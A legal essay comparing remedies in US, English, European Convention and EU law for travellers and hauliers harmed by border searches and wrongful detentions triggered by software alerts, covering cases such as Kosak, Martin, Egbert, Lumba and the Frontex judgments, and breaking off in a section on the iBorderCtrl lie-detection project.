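The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for harm that its employees negligently cause. It makes an exception for claims "arising in respect of" the detention of goods by customs officers. Customs agents seized a collection of Asian art from Joseph Kosak, a serviceman returning from Guam. A jury acquitted him of smuggling and he got the collection back, but he claimed $12,310 for pieces he said were damaged. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the exception barred his claim because it covers careless handling of detained goods as well as the decision to detain them.

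The Court was partly reassured that owners could sue the responsible officers personally. Congress largely removed that option in 1988 by making the United States the only defendant for its employees' negligence at work, even where an exception then defeats the claim. An amendment in 2000 reopened some claims over property that the government seizes for forfeiture, but it does not help someone if officers only examined their lorry.

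The government can still settle claims voluntarily. Under 19 U.S.C. § 1630, it may pay up to $50,000 for private property that a customs officer damages, but not for commercial property. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3723, the head of an agency may pay up to $1,000 for damage that an employee negligently caused. Both have a one-year deadline and require the owner to accept the payment as full settlement.

Suppose a refrigerated lorry brings vegetables into Laredo, Texas. Software highlights a dense patch in the trailer's front wall, and an officer thinks it looks odd. Officers unload the pallets in the heat and drill into the wall, where they find a steel plate from an old repair. The haulier faces a $6,000 repair bill, the importer loses $14,000 of vegetables, and the unloading costs $900.

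The detention exception would almost certainly block a lawsuit over the trailer and the load. Both are commercial property, so the $50,000 power does not apply. The haulier and the importer could each ask for up to $1,000, but only if an employee was negligent, and an officer who reasonably trusted approved software may not have been. Customs rules also make the importer pay for preparing goods for examination. The government would therefore pay at most $2,000 of the $20,900, and quite possibly nothing. If the drilling was unconstitutional under *Rivas*, a smuggler could ask a judge to exclude the drugs, but the haulier has no evidence to exclude. (The driver's own claim for being held is a separate matter, as is any claim against the software's supplier.)

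A family whose camper van suffered the same $6,000 of damage could receive the full amount if CBP agreed to pay. The commercial exclusion is hard to defend when CBP plans to scan a larger share of lorries than of cars. Congress could repeal it and require payment whenever a destructive search finds nothing. CBP would then have to count those searches to budget for the payments.

Under British law, section 144 of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 prevents an owner from recovering damages for the detention of goods if officers had reasonable grounds for it, but preserves any right to compensation for damage to the goods themselves. At Dover, the haulier could therefore seek the cost of repairs, but would still have to show that the officers were negligent or otherwise liable. A software alert would matter more legally at Dover than at Laredo, because the government could cite it as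 reasonable grounds for the detention and so avoid paying for the delay.

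## Compensation for people detained by mistake

The exception that bars the haulier's claim at Laredo covers detained goods, not detained people. If customs officers lock someone in a room, that person can therefore sue the United States, although other exceptions may bar the claim.

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian engineer flies from Lisbon to Newark, New Jersey, and lands at nine in the morning with a valid passport. Face recognition software matches her with a woman wanted for fraud. A CBP officer takes her passport and phone, locks her in a side room and turns to other passengers. The wanted woman's file contains fingerprints, and comparing them with the engineer's would take ten minutes, but the officer trusts the match. At three in the afternoon a colleague takes the engineer's fingerprints, sees that they are different and lets her go. She has lost six hours and a $600 connecting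 flight.

### The steps of a federal tort claim

Foreigners as well as citizens can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which waives sovereign immunity for many wrongs by federal employees. Before suing, a person detained by mistake must send U.S. Customs and Border Protection a written claim for an exact sum, usually on Standard Form 95. A judge cannot normally award more than that sum, so claimants should add up their losses before filing.

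A person detained by mistake has two years to file a claim with CBP. If CBP rejects the claim by letter, she has six months to sue. If CBP does not answer within six months, she can treat the silence as a rejection. She should keep a dated copy of the claim. In *Garcia-Velsquez v. United States Government* (2014), a Texas case, the government attached the claimant's own form to its motion to dismiss, and the judge took the filing date from it.

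The two-year deadline for filing a claim can pass while a person is still detained. ICE held Davino Watson, a US citizen, for about three and a half years after officers searched their records for his father and picked the file of another man with a similar name. A judge awarded him $82,500 for the first 27 days. In *Watson v. United States* (2017), an appeals court overturned the award because he had filed too late, even though he was still in custody when the deadline passed.

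The engineer's claim must also rest on a tort in state law, because the Act creates none. The Act makes the government liable where a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the events happened. In New Jersey, false imprisonment means detaining people against their will without legal authority. The locked door proves the detention, so the dispute will be over whether there was legal authority for it.

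Border officers' inspection powers can allow them to hold people for several hours. In *Tabbaa v. Chertoff* (2007), officers near Buffalo held US citizens returning from an Islamic conference in Toronto for four to six hours while they questioned, searched and fingerprinted them. The federal appeals court for New York ruled that this was a routine inspection and required no suspicion. The ruling does not bind courts in New Jersey, but a government lawyer would certainly cite it. The engineer could answer that the Buffalo officers were carrying out an inspection, whereas the officers in her case stopped inspecting within minutes and then kept her waiting for no purpose.

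The Act excludes claims for eleven intentional torts, including false imprisonment. In 1974, after federal agents had raided the wrong houses, Congress added the *law-enforcement proviso*, which restored claims for six of these torts when the wrongdoer is an officer with power to search, seize evidence or make arrests. CBP officers have those powers, so the engineer's claim survives. It would fail if a private contractor's guard had locked the door, because the Act does not cover contractors. It would also fail if CBP had stopped her at Dublin airport, where its officers check passengers before they fly to America, because the Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

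Her biggest obstacle is the *discretionary-function exception*, which protects the government when an employee exercises discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts first ask whether a statute, regulation or policy dictated what the employee had to do. If the employee had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind of policy judgement that Congress meant to protect. CBP's decisions to buy the software, set its match threshold and fill its watchlist almost certainly qualify. The engineer should therefore not base her case on a badly chosen threshold, even if it caused the false alert. She has a stronger claim over the officer's failure to compare the fingerprints, which looks more like carelessness than a policy judgement.

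This test gives agencies an incentive to write fewer safeguards, because doing so can reduce their liability. If CBP's manual required officers to take fingerprints before holding anyone on a face match, the officer would have had no choice, and the exception would not apply. If the manual has no such rule, the government has a better defence. The withdrawal of Homeland Security's 2023 directive on facial recognition may have reduced the government's liability in this way, whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

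### What *Martin* decided and left open

The most important recent ruling on the Act also concerns an officer who said he relied on a device. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team broke into a house in suburban Atlanta, set off a stun grenade, handcuffed Toi Cliatt and pointed a gun at his partner, Trina Martin. Martin's seven-year-old son was in the house. The team was looking for a gang hideout at a different address. Its leader, Lawrence Guerra, says his personal GPS device took him to the wrong house, but nobody could check this because he threw the device away soon after. The agents had also missed the street sign and the house number on the mailbox.

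In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected two rules that only the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, had followed. Under the first, the discretionary-function exception did not bar claims for false arrest and similar torts, because the law-enforcement proviso was thought to override every exception in the Act. The Supreme Court held that the proviso overrides only the intentional-tort exception, because the two are in the same sentence. The second rule gave the government a defence under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause whenever an officer's actions had "some nexus with furthering federal policy" and reasonably complied with federal law. The Court held that no such defence exists under the Act, which is itself federal law and requires courts to apply state tort law.

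The Court left open whether the discretionary-function exception can ever protect the government after a raid on the wrong house, and acknowledged that lower courts disagree. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, has held that the exception does not protect "individual carelessness or laziness". The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, has held that officials never have discretion to violate the Constitution. The Eleventh Circuit had suggested that the exception bars any claim unless federal law specifically prescribed what the officer should have done. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that there was reason to think the exception might not apply to the family's claims.

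The American Constitution Society (2025), a progressive lawyers' group, complained that the Court had chosen to "gently nudge" the Eleventh Circuit instead of clearly directing it. On 7 October 2026, three judges of that court still held that the exception shielded the government, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). The judges considered themselves bound by their court's earlier decisions but encouraged the full court to revisit them, which the family's lawyer plans to request.

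For now, this leaves people whom federal officers wrongly hold at Atlanta or Miami in a poor position. Before *Martin*, the discretionary-function exception did not bar their false imprisonment claims, but they had to overcome the Supremacy Clause defence. *Martin* removed that defence but made the claims subject to the exception. If the engineer had landed in Atlanta, she would probably lose at this stage. At Newark she has a reasonable chance, especially if she can show that the long wait violated the Fourth Amendment.

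### Penny McCarthy's claim

A case from Arizona shows how slowly the procedure works even for someone with good lawyers. In March 2024, six officers of the US Marshals Service, which pursues federal fugitives, pointed guns at Penny McCarthy, a 66-year-old woman doing yard work outside her house in Phoenix. They had a 1999 warrant for Carole Rozak, who had failed to report to a probation officer. The Institute for Justice, the public interest law firm that represents McCarthy, says Rozak is Canadian, is more than four years older than McCarthy, and may have used parts of McCarthy's maiden name as an alias.

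The Institute for Justice's complaint, *Penny Lynn McCarthy v. United States of America*, alleges that the officers had a full-page printout of McCarthy's Facebook picture in their vehicle and would not let her show any identification. One of them told her that her fingerprints matched Rozak's, which was false. Officers strip-searched her three times and held her overnight. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month, after a proper comparison of her fingerprints and DNA.

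McCarthy sent the Marshals Service her Standard Form 95 on 26 November 2024. It did not reply, so after six months she could treat the claim as refused, and she sued the government and the officers, whose names she did not know. The government asked the court to dismiss her claim under the Act, arguing that the complaint was too long and repetitive. On 27 February 2026, Judge Roslyn Silver of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona denied that request and ordered the government to answer McCarthy's question about who the officers were, a stage that had taken her almost two years to reach.

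McCarthy's lawyers announced the ruling in *Woman Suing US Marshals Over False Arrest Overcomes Critical Legal Hurdle* (2026), but Silver decided only that the complaint was acceptable in form. She did not rule on the discretionary-function exception or on whether McCarthy can sue the officers personally. The case has no known final outcome.

Most people held for a few hours would not get this far because the sums are too small. Watson's award came to about $3,056 a day, or $764 for six hours. Adding the missed flight would bring the engineer's claim to $1,364. The Act limits a lawyer's fee to 25% of what a lawsuit recovers, which here is $341, less than the cost of filing the case. A judge would probably award more for the first hours of a detention than for the same amount of time on the twentieth day, but not enough to attract a lawyer. The Act also excludes punitive damages and juries.

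### Suing the officer personally

The engineer cannot bring a false imprisonment or negligence claim against the officer who left her in the room, because the 1988 law that protects customs officers when they damage goods also protects them when they harm people. The law makes an exception for violations of the Constitution, but Congress has never passed a general statute that lets people claim damages from federal officers for such violations.

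The Supreme Court created a limited right to sue federal officers for damages over constitutional violations in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), after narcotics agents searched a man's home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court recognised two more kinds of claim, in 1979 and 1980, and has refused to add any since.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) largely ended *Bivens* claims by people whom border agents have harmed. Robert Boule ran an inn beside the Canadian border in Washington state. He alleged that a Border Patrol agent, Erik Egbert, came onto his property to question a Turkish guest, threw Boule to the ground when Boule asked him to leave, and later retaliated for Boule's complaint by prompting a tax audit. The Court held that a judge must not allow a new kind of *Bivens* claim if there is any reason to think that Congress is better placed to decide the matter. It found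 that the effect of border agents' work on national security and the existence of a Border Patrol complaints procedure were each reason enough. The procedure was sufficient even though Boule had no right to take part in it or to appeal.

Sotomayor, writing for three justices, objected that Boule was an American on his own property who accused an officer of ordinary excessive force, much as in *Bivens*. Her objection is persuasive, because the national security argument would protect an agent even where the case has no real connection with national security. But Boule lost even on those facts, so the engineer has almost no chance. She was at a port of entry, the officer was checking a watchlist, and CBP would point to its own complaints office.

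McCarthy's lawyers drafted her complaint with this problem in mind. It states that Phoenix is not a border town and that the officers were not enforcing immigration law or addressing a risk to national security. The engineer could not truthfully make any of these claims. The Atlanta family also had an advantage over her, because agents broke into their home, which is close to what happened in *Bivens*. *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules* (Lupiani, 2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit's October ruling allowed the family's constitutional claim against Guerra to proceed.

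Local police are easier to sue, since a federal statute from 1871 allows damages claims against state and local officials who violate the Constitution. The Institute for Justice's *Ty‘Ran Dixon Spent 67 Days in Jail in Mistaken Identity Nightmare* (2025) describes how police looking for a much smaller man named Tyren Dickson arrested Dixon when he returned from an international flight. Florida deputies jailed Jennifer Heath Box for three days because she shared part of her name with a much younger suspect. A federal court refused them qualified immunity in September 2025. If CBP had handed the engineer to a county deputy, she might have had a better claim against the deputy than against the officer who made the mistake.

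### False imprisonment in England

If the engineer landed at Heathrow instead, and the officer worked for Border Force, her claim would be simpler under English law. The Home Office is liable for its officers' torts, and she would have six years to sue without having to file an administrative claim first. She would have to prove that officers confined her, but not that anyone was careless. The Home Office would then have to prove that it had lawful authority to detain her.

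*R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans (No 2)* (2000) shows how strict this rule is. Michelle Evans was serving several prison sentences, and the governor calculated her release date by the method the courts had laid down. The courts then decided the method was wrong, which meant she had spent 59 days too long in prison. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held the governor liable for false imprisonment and upheld an award of £5,000, because being blameless is no defence once the power to detain has run out.

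*R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) concerns officials who have the power to detain but misuse it. The Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners after their sentences while it tried to deport them, but it secretly applied an almost blanket policy of detaining them. The UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three that detaining Walumba Lumba under the secret policy was false imprisonment. A serious error of public law makes a detention unlawful if it bears on the decision to detain. The Home Office was therefore liable even though it would have detained him lawfully under the published policy, but for that reason he received £1 in damages.

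These cases considerably strengthen the engineer's claim. If Border Force guidance told officers to compare the faces themselves before acting on an alert, as the Home Office's rules at Holyhead did, then an officer who skipped that step breached the published policy. Under *Lumba*, the breach could make the detention unlawful from the start. The engineer should also get more than £1, because a proper check would have freed her. If that check would have taken 20 minutes, the error kept her detained for an extra 5 hours and 40 minutes.

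English courts have rough guideline figures for wrongful detention. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the Court of Appeal suggested £500 for the first hour and about £3,000 for a full day, with the hourly rate falling as the detention continues. Prices have about doubled since, so a traveller wrongly held for several hours might expect £2,000 to £3,500, plus the cost of a missed flight.

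### When the mistake is lawful

The Home Office would reply that it had authority to detain the person. False imprisonment doesn't require fault, but the powers that justify detention often depend on what an officer reasonably believed, so the officer's conduct still matters.

Schedule 2 to the Immigration Act 1971 lets immigration officers examine people who arrive in the country and detain them until the examination is over. Officers do not need to suspect anything, so a wrong match does not make the detention unlawful. But detention must serve the examination and can last only as long as is reasonable for that purpose, a limit that goes back to *R v Governor of Durham Prison, ex parte Hardial Singh* (1983). A court would allow for delays caused by a busy morning and a queue of other passengers. It would be much less sympathetic if officers held a passenger for five hours without trying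 to examine her, when they could have resolved the matter in ten minutes.

If the officer arrested her for fraud instead, the Home Office would need reasonable grounds for suspicion. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that officers may rely on what others tell them, even if it turns out to be false. The test is whether a reasonable person would have found the information in the arresting officer's mind suspicious.

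*Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001) applies this to a computer entry. A check on the Police National Computer wrongly suggested that someone in a car might be armed, and an officer arrested a man because of it. The Court of Appeal held that such an entry will usually give an officer reasonable grounds, but that where nothing is urgent, the officer may have to make further inquiries first. That exception fits the engineer's case. An officer facing a possible gun in the street has to act at once, but the officer at Heathrow already had the engineer's passport, and a locked door kept her from leaving.

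A face match is also weaker evidence than a police record about a named person. An officer who knew that only 15% of alerts were right, as at the invented port, would struggle to show solid grounds for a long detention. But the test in *O'Hara* depends on what was in the officer's mind, so an officer who had not been told the error rate might have a better defence. Agencies should not benefit from keeping their staff ignorant. Publishing the error rates and including them in the guidance would remedy this, because a court could then judge the officer's inquiries against that guidance.

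### The treaty right to compensation

Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of Article 5 "an enforceable right to compensation". In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people claim this compensation in national courts, normally within a year. Such a claim matters most when national law allowed a detention that the Convention forbids.

The engineer must first show that the state deprived her of her liberty. In *Gahramanov v Azerbaijan* (2013), border officers at Baku airport stopped a passenger because a database listed him as someone to be stopped. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 5 does not apply if officials hold a passenger only to clarify the situation, and for no longer than the formalities strictly require. In *Kasparov v Russia* (2016), police at a Moscow airport held Garry Kasparov for five hours on suspicion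 of having a forged ticket, until he had missed his flight to an opposition rally. The court held that this was an unlawful deprivation of liberty. The engineer's six hours behind a locked door, with no formalities under way, look more like Kasparov's detention, though her first half hour probably falls under the *Gahramanov* rule.

Good faith alone does not make a detention lawful, though it is required. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v United Kingdom* (1990), the court accepted that officers had honestly suspected three people of terrorism but found that the government had not produced enough facts to satisfy an objective observer. *Saadi v United Kingdom* (2008) requires border detention to be in good faith, closely connected with preventing unauthorised entry, in suitable conditions and of reasonable length. If an honest officer forgets about a passenger, the detention fails the requirement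 of reasonable length. A state may make compensation depend on proof of damage, but distress and a missed flight should be enough to qualify.

Article 9(5) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses nearly the same words for victims of "unlawful arrest or detention". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained in *General Comment No. 35* (2014) that this includes detention that breaks either national law or the Covenant itself, for example because it is arbitrary. Detention that national law allows can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. An acquittal does not by itself make the earlier detention unlawful, so an innocent person has no automatic right to payment. The committee also says that compensation must be a right, not a favour or left to the state's discretion.

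The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles are not self-executing, which means that people cannot enforce them in American courts without a statute. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). The engineer cannot complain to the UN committee either, because the United States has not accepted its procedure for individual complaints. (Neither has Britain, but people there can take a Convention claim to Strasbourg.)

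When the United States ratified the treaty, it also said it understood Article 9(5) to require that victims have effective means to seek compensation from "either the responsible individual or the appropriate governmental entity", subject to the reasonable requirements of domestic law. American law may not always meet even this low standard. At Atlanta, *Egbert* would protect the officer and the discretionary-function exception would protect the government, so the engineer could prove an unlawful detention and still have nobody to collect from.

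### Whether the machine helps the state

| Where she lands | Whom she can realistically sue | What decides the case | Effect of relying on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | The United States | Whether the missing check was carelessness or a protected choice | Helps to justify the first stop, but not six hours without a check |
| Atlanta | Nobody, under current precedent | The discretionary-function exception | Makes little difference |
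| Heathrow | The Home Office | Whether a statutory power covered all six hours | Can justify suspicion, but not idle waiting |
| Heathrow, then Strasbourg | The United Kingdom | Whether the detention was arbitrary or too long | Counts as evidence if an objective observer would accept it |

In all these places, the software helps the state most at the beginning. The officer can point to an alert instead of a hunch, and needs little justification for a short inspection anyway. In the United States, the software can also shift the cause of a mistake from an officer's carelessness to decisions that the government is free to make badly. If the engineer had waited six hours because CBP had decided that only a specialist could override a match, the government would call this a policy, and she would have a much weaker claim than she has against one inattentive officer. English law has no equivalent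 of the discretionary-function exception for false imprisonment, so the Home Office would still have to justify every hour. (An EU agency's liability for its part in a joint operation and a claim against the software's supplier follow different rules.)

Relying on the software weakens the state's defense as a detention goes on, because an officer who has a quick way to test a match and does not use it will find it harder to argue that continued suspicion is reasonable. The Eleventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to Guerra, holding that a jury could find that he had "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error", even though he blamed his GPS. He could have discovered the device's error by checking the street sign and the mailbox, just as the officer at Newark could have discovered the mistake by checking the fingerprints in the file.

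Records can also decide the case. Guerra could throw away his GPS and leave the family to argue about what it had shown. At Heathrow, the Home Office bears the burden of justifying the detention, so losing the log of the match would mainly damage its own defence.

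## Shared responsibility in joint border operations: the Frontex judgments

At Newark or Heathrow, the engineer would know which government was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in a joint border operation, because national officers stop people while the EU border agency Frontex may have planned the operation, paid for part of it or supplied the aircraft that spotted them. The national force can say it acted on Frontex's information, and Frontex can reply that it only assisted.

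Claims against the two bodies also go to different courts. A claim against the state goes to the national courts and then, if necessary, to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so a claim for damages against Frontex goes to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice decided two such appeals, neither of which concerned AI. Both came from Syrians who said they had been denied the chance to seek asylum in Greece.

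Claimants must show that the agency committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, that they suffered actual damage, and that the breach directly caused it. Judges may examine these conditions in any order and dismiss the claim as soon as one fails. The General Court had therefore rejected both claims without deciding whether Frontex had done anything wrong.

### The family flown to Türkiye

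The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) in *WS and Others v Frontex* concerns a Kurdish couple from Syria and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October Greece returned them to Türkiye in an operation that Frontex coordinated. The family had believed the plane was taking them to Athens, according to Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown*. They fled to Iraq because they feared Türkiye would send them on to Syria.

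The family first complained to Frontex's fundamental rights officer, who waited for the Greek police to investigate. The police eventually refused to share their report because it was confidential. The officer closed the file in October 2020, nearly four years after the first complaint, and the family objected that the final report did not address Frontex's role. In 2021 they sued Frontex for about €136,000.

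The family argued that they would have stayed in Greece and received asylum if Frontex had done its duty. In 2023 the General Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that only member states decide who must leave and who gets asylum, while Frontex provides technical and operational support and may not review those decisions. Any neglect by Frontex therefore could not have caused the return. The court also considered Greece solely responsible for the flight to Türkiye, and treated the costs of living there and fleeing to Iraq as the result of the family's own choices.

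### A duty to ask for the decision

The Court of Justice set most of this aside. Under the regulation then in force, Frontex could coordinate a person's return only if a state had ordered that person to leave in an individual, written and enforceable decision. Frontex therefore had to verify that such a decision existed for each person. The judges distinguished this check from a review of whether the decision was right, which remains a matter for the state.

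Frontex replied that it must be able to trust the documents it receives from national authorities unless it has objective reasons to doubt them. The judges did not need to decide how far Frontex may trust such documents, because Frontex confirmed at the hearing that Greece had never sent a list of people with return decisions, only a list of people who had not applied for asylum. Even if accurate, that list could not show that anyone had ordered the family to leave.

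The judges agreed with the General Court that the host state is responsible for harm caused by members of the joint teams, since the teams work under its instructions. But Frontex is also responsible for its own staff and departments. It draws up the operational plan, and its coordinating officer has to monitor whether everyone respects fundamental rights. If a failure in that work contributed to mistreatment on the flight, Frontex and Greece could both be liable.

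The General Court also had to reconsider the family's decision to flee to Iraq. A claimant's own choice can break the chain of causation, but not if it was a reasonable response to the situation. Earlier cases had concerned experienced companies, and the judges would not expect asylum seekers who feared deportation to Syria to weigh their options as calmly.

The judgment leaves the General Court to decide whether Frontex caused the family's losses. If Greece had issued valid return decisions and Frontex had merely failed to ask for them, the family might have been on the same plane anyway.

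### What Hamoudi had to prove

Alaa Hamoudi says that he landed on the Greek island of Samos on 28 April 2020 with 21 other people. He says police took their phones, drove them to the beach and put them back to sea, where they ended up on a raft with no engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. Forcing people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum is called a *pushback*. Hamoudi also says that a surveillance plane working for Frontex flew over twice, and he claimed €500,000 from the agency.

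His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, and four screenshots from videos in that article. The General Court could not clearly recognise him in the screenshots. It dismissed the claim for lack of conclusive proof that he had been there, without hearing him or ordering Frontex to produce any documents.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) in *Hamoudi v Frontex* lowered the standard of proof. A person who claims to be the victim of a pushback in an operation involving Frontex needs only *prima facie* evidence that the pushback happened and that they were present. This evidence is enough unless someone rebuts it. The person's account must be detailed, specific, consistent and credible. Hamoudi's statement, supported by the article, met this test even though he remembered only the month of his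 journey and had not identified anyone else in the group.

The judges eased the burden of proof for several reasons. People in Hamoudi's position can hardly collect proof, especially after police have confiscated their phones, and the authorities do not record who they are. Frontex was running two operations in the area and probably had relevant information. A damages claim may also be the only effective way to bring the agency before an EU court, so demanding conclusive proof could give Frontex "de facto immunity". EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that a phone's location data can help victims prove where they were, but this is of little help if the police have kept the phone.

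Once a claimant has produced prima facie evidence, the General Court must investigate, which in this case meant obtaining all the relevant information Frontex held. Hamoudi had asked for the operational plan, reports from Frontex's incident database and an investigation report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Leaked parts of the OLAF report mention expulsions on the same two days and state that two Frontex units had found the Bellingcat article credible. If nothing in the investigation rebuts Hamoudi's evidence, the General Court must treat the pushback and his presence as proved. Frontex cannot rebut the evidence just by saying nobody told it about the incident.

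The judges applied the lower standard of proof only to whether the pushback happened and whether Hamoudi was there. He must still show that Frontex committed a serious breach that directly caused his damage, though the documents that Frontex has to hand over may help him do so. Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026) interprets the judgment as also making it easier to prove that Frontex was involved and caused the harm, which goes further than the text.

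The Court of Justice sent both cases back to the General Court. Carlier and Frasca wrote in *Time to ring the Bell* (April 2026) that causation, damage and compensation all remained open. Neither case appears to have had a ruling since.

### If an agency drone triggers the stop

No EU court has ruled on a case like the following, so applying the two judgments to it is inference. Suppose Frontex flies a drone along a land border during a joint operation. The drone's software loses track of a group that has just crossed illegally, detects a local resident on a nearby path and labels him as one of the group. A Frontex operator passes his position to the national police, who take his phone, ignore his residence permit and hold him in a van for eight hours. National law requires reasonable suspicion, and a national court would find that one unchecked alert did not meet that standard.

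To sue Frontex, the man must first identify a rule that it broke. He cannot rely on the duty in *WS*, because it comes from the rules on return operations, and Frontex has no equivalent duty to verify the grounds for every police stop. The operational plan is more promising, because it binds both Frontex and the host state and must describe their tasks and how they will protect fundamental rights. If the plan told operators to watch the video before passing on an alert, and the operator in his case did not, he could point to a specific breach. If the plan contains no such instruction, he has to rely on Frontex's general duty to monitor fundamental rights. A judge may not consider a breach of that duty serious enough, because EU courts find a serious breach more readily where a rule leaves the agency little discretion. Vague instructions can therefore protect the agency that writes them, as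 they can under the American discretionary-function exception.

He may also have trouble relying on *Hamoudi*, because the General Court could limit the lower standard to pushbacks. Police took his phone and Frontex has the recording, but he was not expelled, and the police may have written down his name. Even if the court did limit the standard, he could still use an older rule, restated in *Hamoudi*, that it may not simply dismiss a claim for lack of evidence if it could order a document that would remove the doubt. The claimant has to give some indication of why the document would be useful, so he should ask for particular logs and explain what each could prove.

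| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video and tracking data, with times | Frontex or its contractor | Whether the software confused him with someone else |
| Alert, score and the operator's actions | Frontex | Whether anyone checked the alert before passing it on |
| Message to the police control room | Frontex and the police | What Frontex told the police, and when |
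| Dispatch record and officers' notes | The police | Whether the officers had another reason to stop him |
| Operational plan and incident reports | Frontex and the host state | Who had to check the alert, and whether anyone reported the mistake |

The message to the control room would probably matter most. If Frontex sent it after the police had stopped the man, it did not cause the stop. If it called him a suspected illegal entrant and the officers recorded no other reason for the stop, he has a good argument that it was the determining cause. EU law requires a determining cause, so showing only that the police would not have stopped him without the message is not enough. If Frontex reported only a person on a path and the police supplied the suspicion, his claim against Frontex is much weaker. The state would probably be responsible for most of the eight hours in any case, because its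 officers ignored the permit.

A shared database raises a different difficulty if Frontex staff and national officers can both add records and a false one leads to the stop. The man may be unable to show which body made the mistake without logs of who created or changed the record, who searched for it and what the officers saw on their screen. For the Entry/Exit System, EU law already names the state responsible for each crossing record.

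In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), the Court of Justice solved a similar problem by holding the EU's police agency jointly and severally liable with a member state for a data leak. The victim can claim the full sum from either body, and the two settle their shares afterwards. If the man's loss came to €10,000 and Frontex was 20% to blame, he could collect all of it from Frontex, which could then recover €8,000 from the state. If each body owed only its own share, he would get €2,000 from Frontex and have to sue the state for the rest.

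The courts have not decided whether joint and several liability applies to Frontex. The family in *WS* had not raised the point in time, so the judges refused to consider it. They also described such liability as an exception to the general rules, and Europol's regulation had provided a basis for it. Carlier and Frasca expect separate findings against Frontex and the state, at least in the two cases that were sent back.

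The pending case *FM v Frontex* is closer to the drone example. A Sudanese asylum seeker in Libya alleges that Frontex gives Libyan authorities the positions of migrant boats, which they then intercept. He wants Frontex to stop sharing the data and is not asking for damages. According to Verfassungsblog, the General Court decided in April 2025 to consider Frontex's admissibility objection together with the merits. A ruling could clarify how far an agency is responsible for what others do with location data it supplies.

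### Whether national authorities should answer alone

One can reasonably argue that the state should be solely responsible, because national authorities decide whom to stop or deport and Frontex cannot overrule them. Eurojus reports that Advocate General Rimvydas Norkus, in his independent opinion to the Court of Justice in *Hamoudi*, doubted whether judges should ease the burden of proof against an agency with "more limited powers". Officers might also check an alert less carefully if they expected Frontex to share the blame. Suing the state can bring quicker results too. The family in *WS* settled their Strasbourg case against Greece in 2023 for €75,000 plus costs, while their claim against Frontex is still undecided.

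The judges accepted that states keep the final decision on returns, that the host state is responsible for the joint teams, and that claimants must still prove that Frontex directly caused their harm. They rejected only the conclusion that the state's power to decide means Frontex cannot be at fault. They were right, because Greece's power to deport the family did not stop Frontex from asking to see the return decisions.

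Frontex also has some power of its own, because its executive director must suspend, end or stop funding an activity if he considers that serious or persistent violations of fundamental rights are connected with it. He did not use this power in 2025, according to World Border Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. If states alone had to pay compensation, Frontex would have less reason to use this power.

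Victims cannot always count on a remedy against the state either. Euronews' *Poland, Latvia violated human rights by removing migrants to Belarus* (2026) reports that the Strasbourg court ruled against both countries on 24 November 2026. But Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) objects that the court found summary returns in this setting to breach the ban on torture only where people had evident personal vulnerabilities or could show a real and immediate threat to life or risk of ill-treatment.

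The strongest remaining objection to shared responsibility is practical. Carlier and Frasca warn that the European Court of Human Rights may no longer be able to hold a state liable for all the damage from a joint operation, because the court has no jurisdiction over the part attributable to an EU agency. The man in the van might then have to sue twice, in two court systems, over the same eight hours. Joint and several liability would be a better answer than exempting Frontex, because he could recover everything from one defendant and leave the state and Frontex to dispute the logs between themselves.

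## Automated lie detection and the EU AI Act

In *Hamoudi*, the Court of Justice eased the burden of proof partly because Frontex probably held the evidence that the claimant lacked. EU judges were less favourable to the politician Patrick Breyer, who sought access to the files of iBorderCtrl, a research project on automated lie detection. An animated officer questioned travellers, and software judged from their faces whether they were lying. The project ran from 2016 to August 2019, cost the EU about €4.5 million and produced a prototype. Interest in the technology has continued since then. *High-Risk AI Systems*, an article on how EU law applies to lie detectors at borders, describes the technology as offering "significant opportunities".

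### An interview with an animated officer

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. At home, the traveller uploads an image of their passport to a website.
2. An avatar, a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform, asks for the traveller's surname, citizenship and reason for the trip, among other things. A webcam records the answers.
3. The traveller receives a QR code to show at the border.
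4. A guard scans the code, takes fingerprints and compares the picture from the interview with the passport. The guard's tablet shows a truthfulness score out of 100.
5. The system labels travellers "medium risk" or "high risk" if it considers enough of their answers false.

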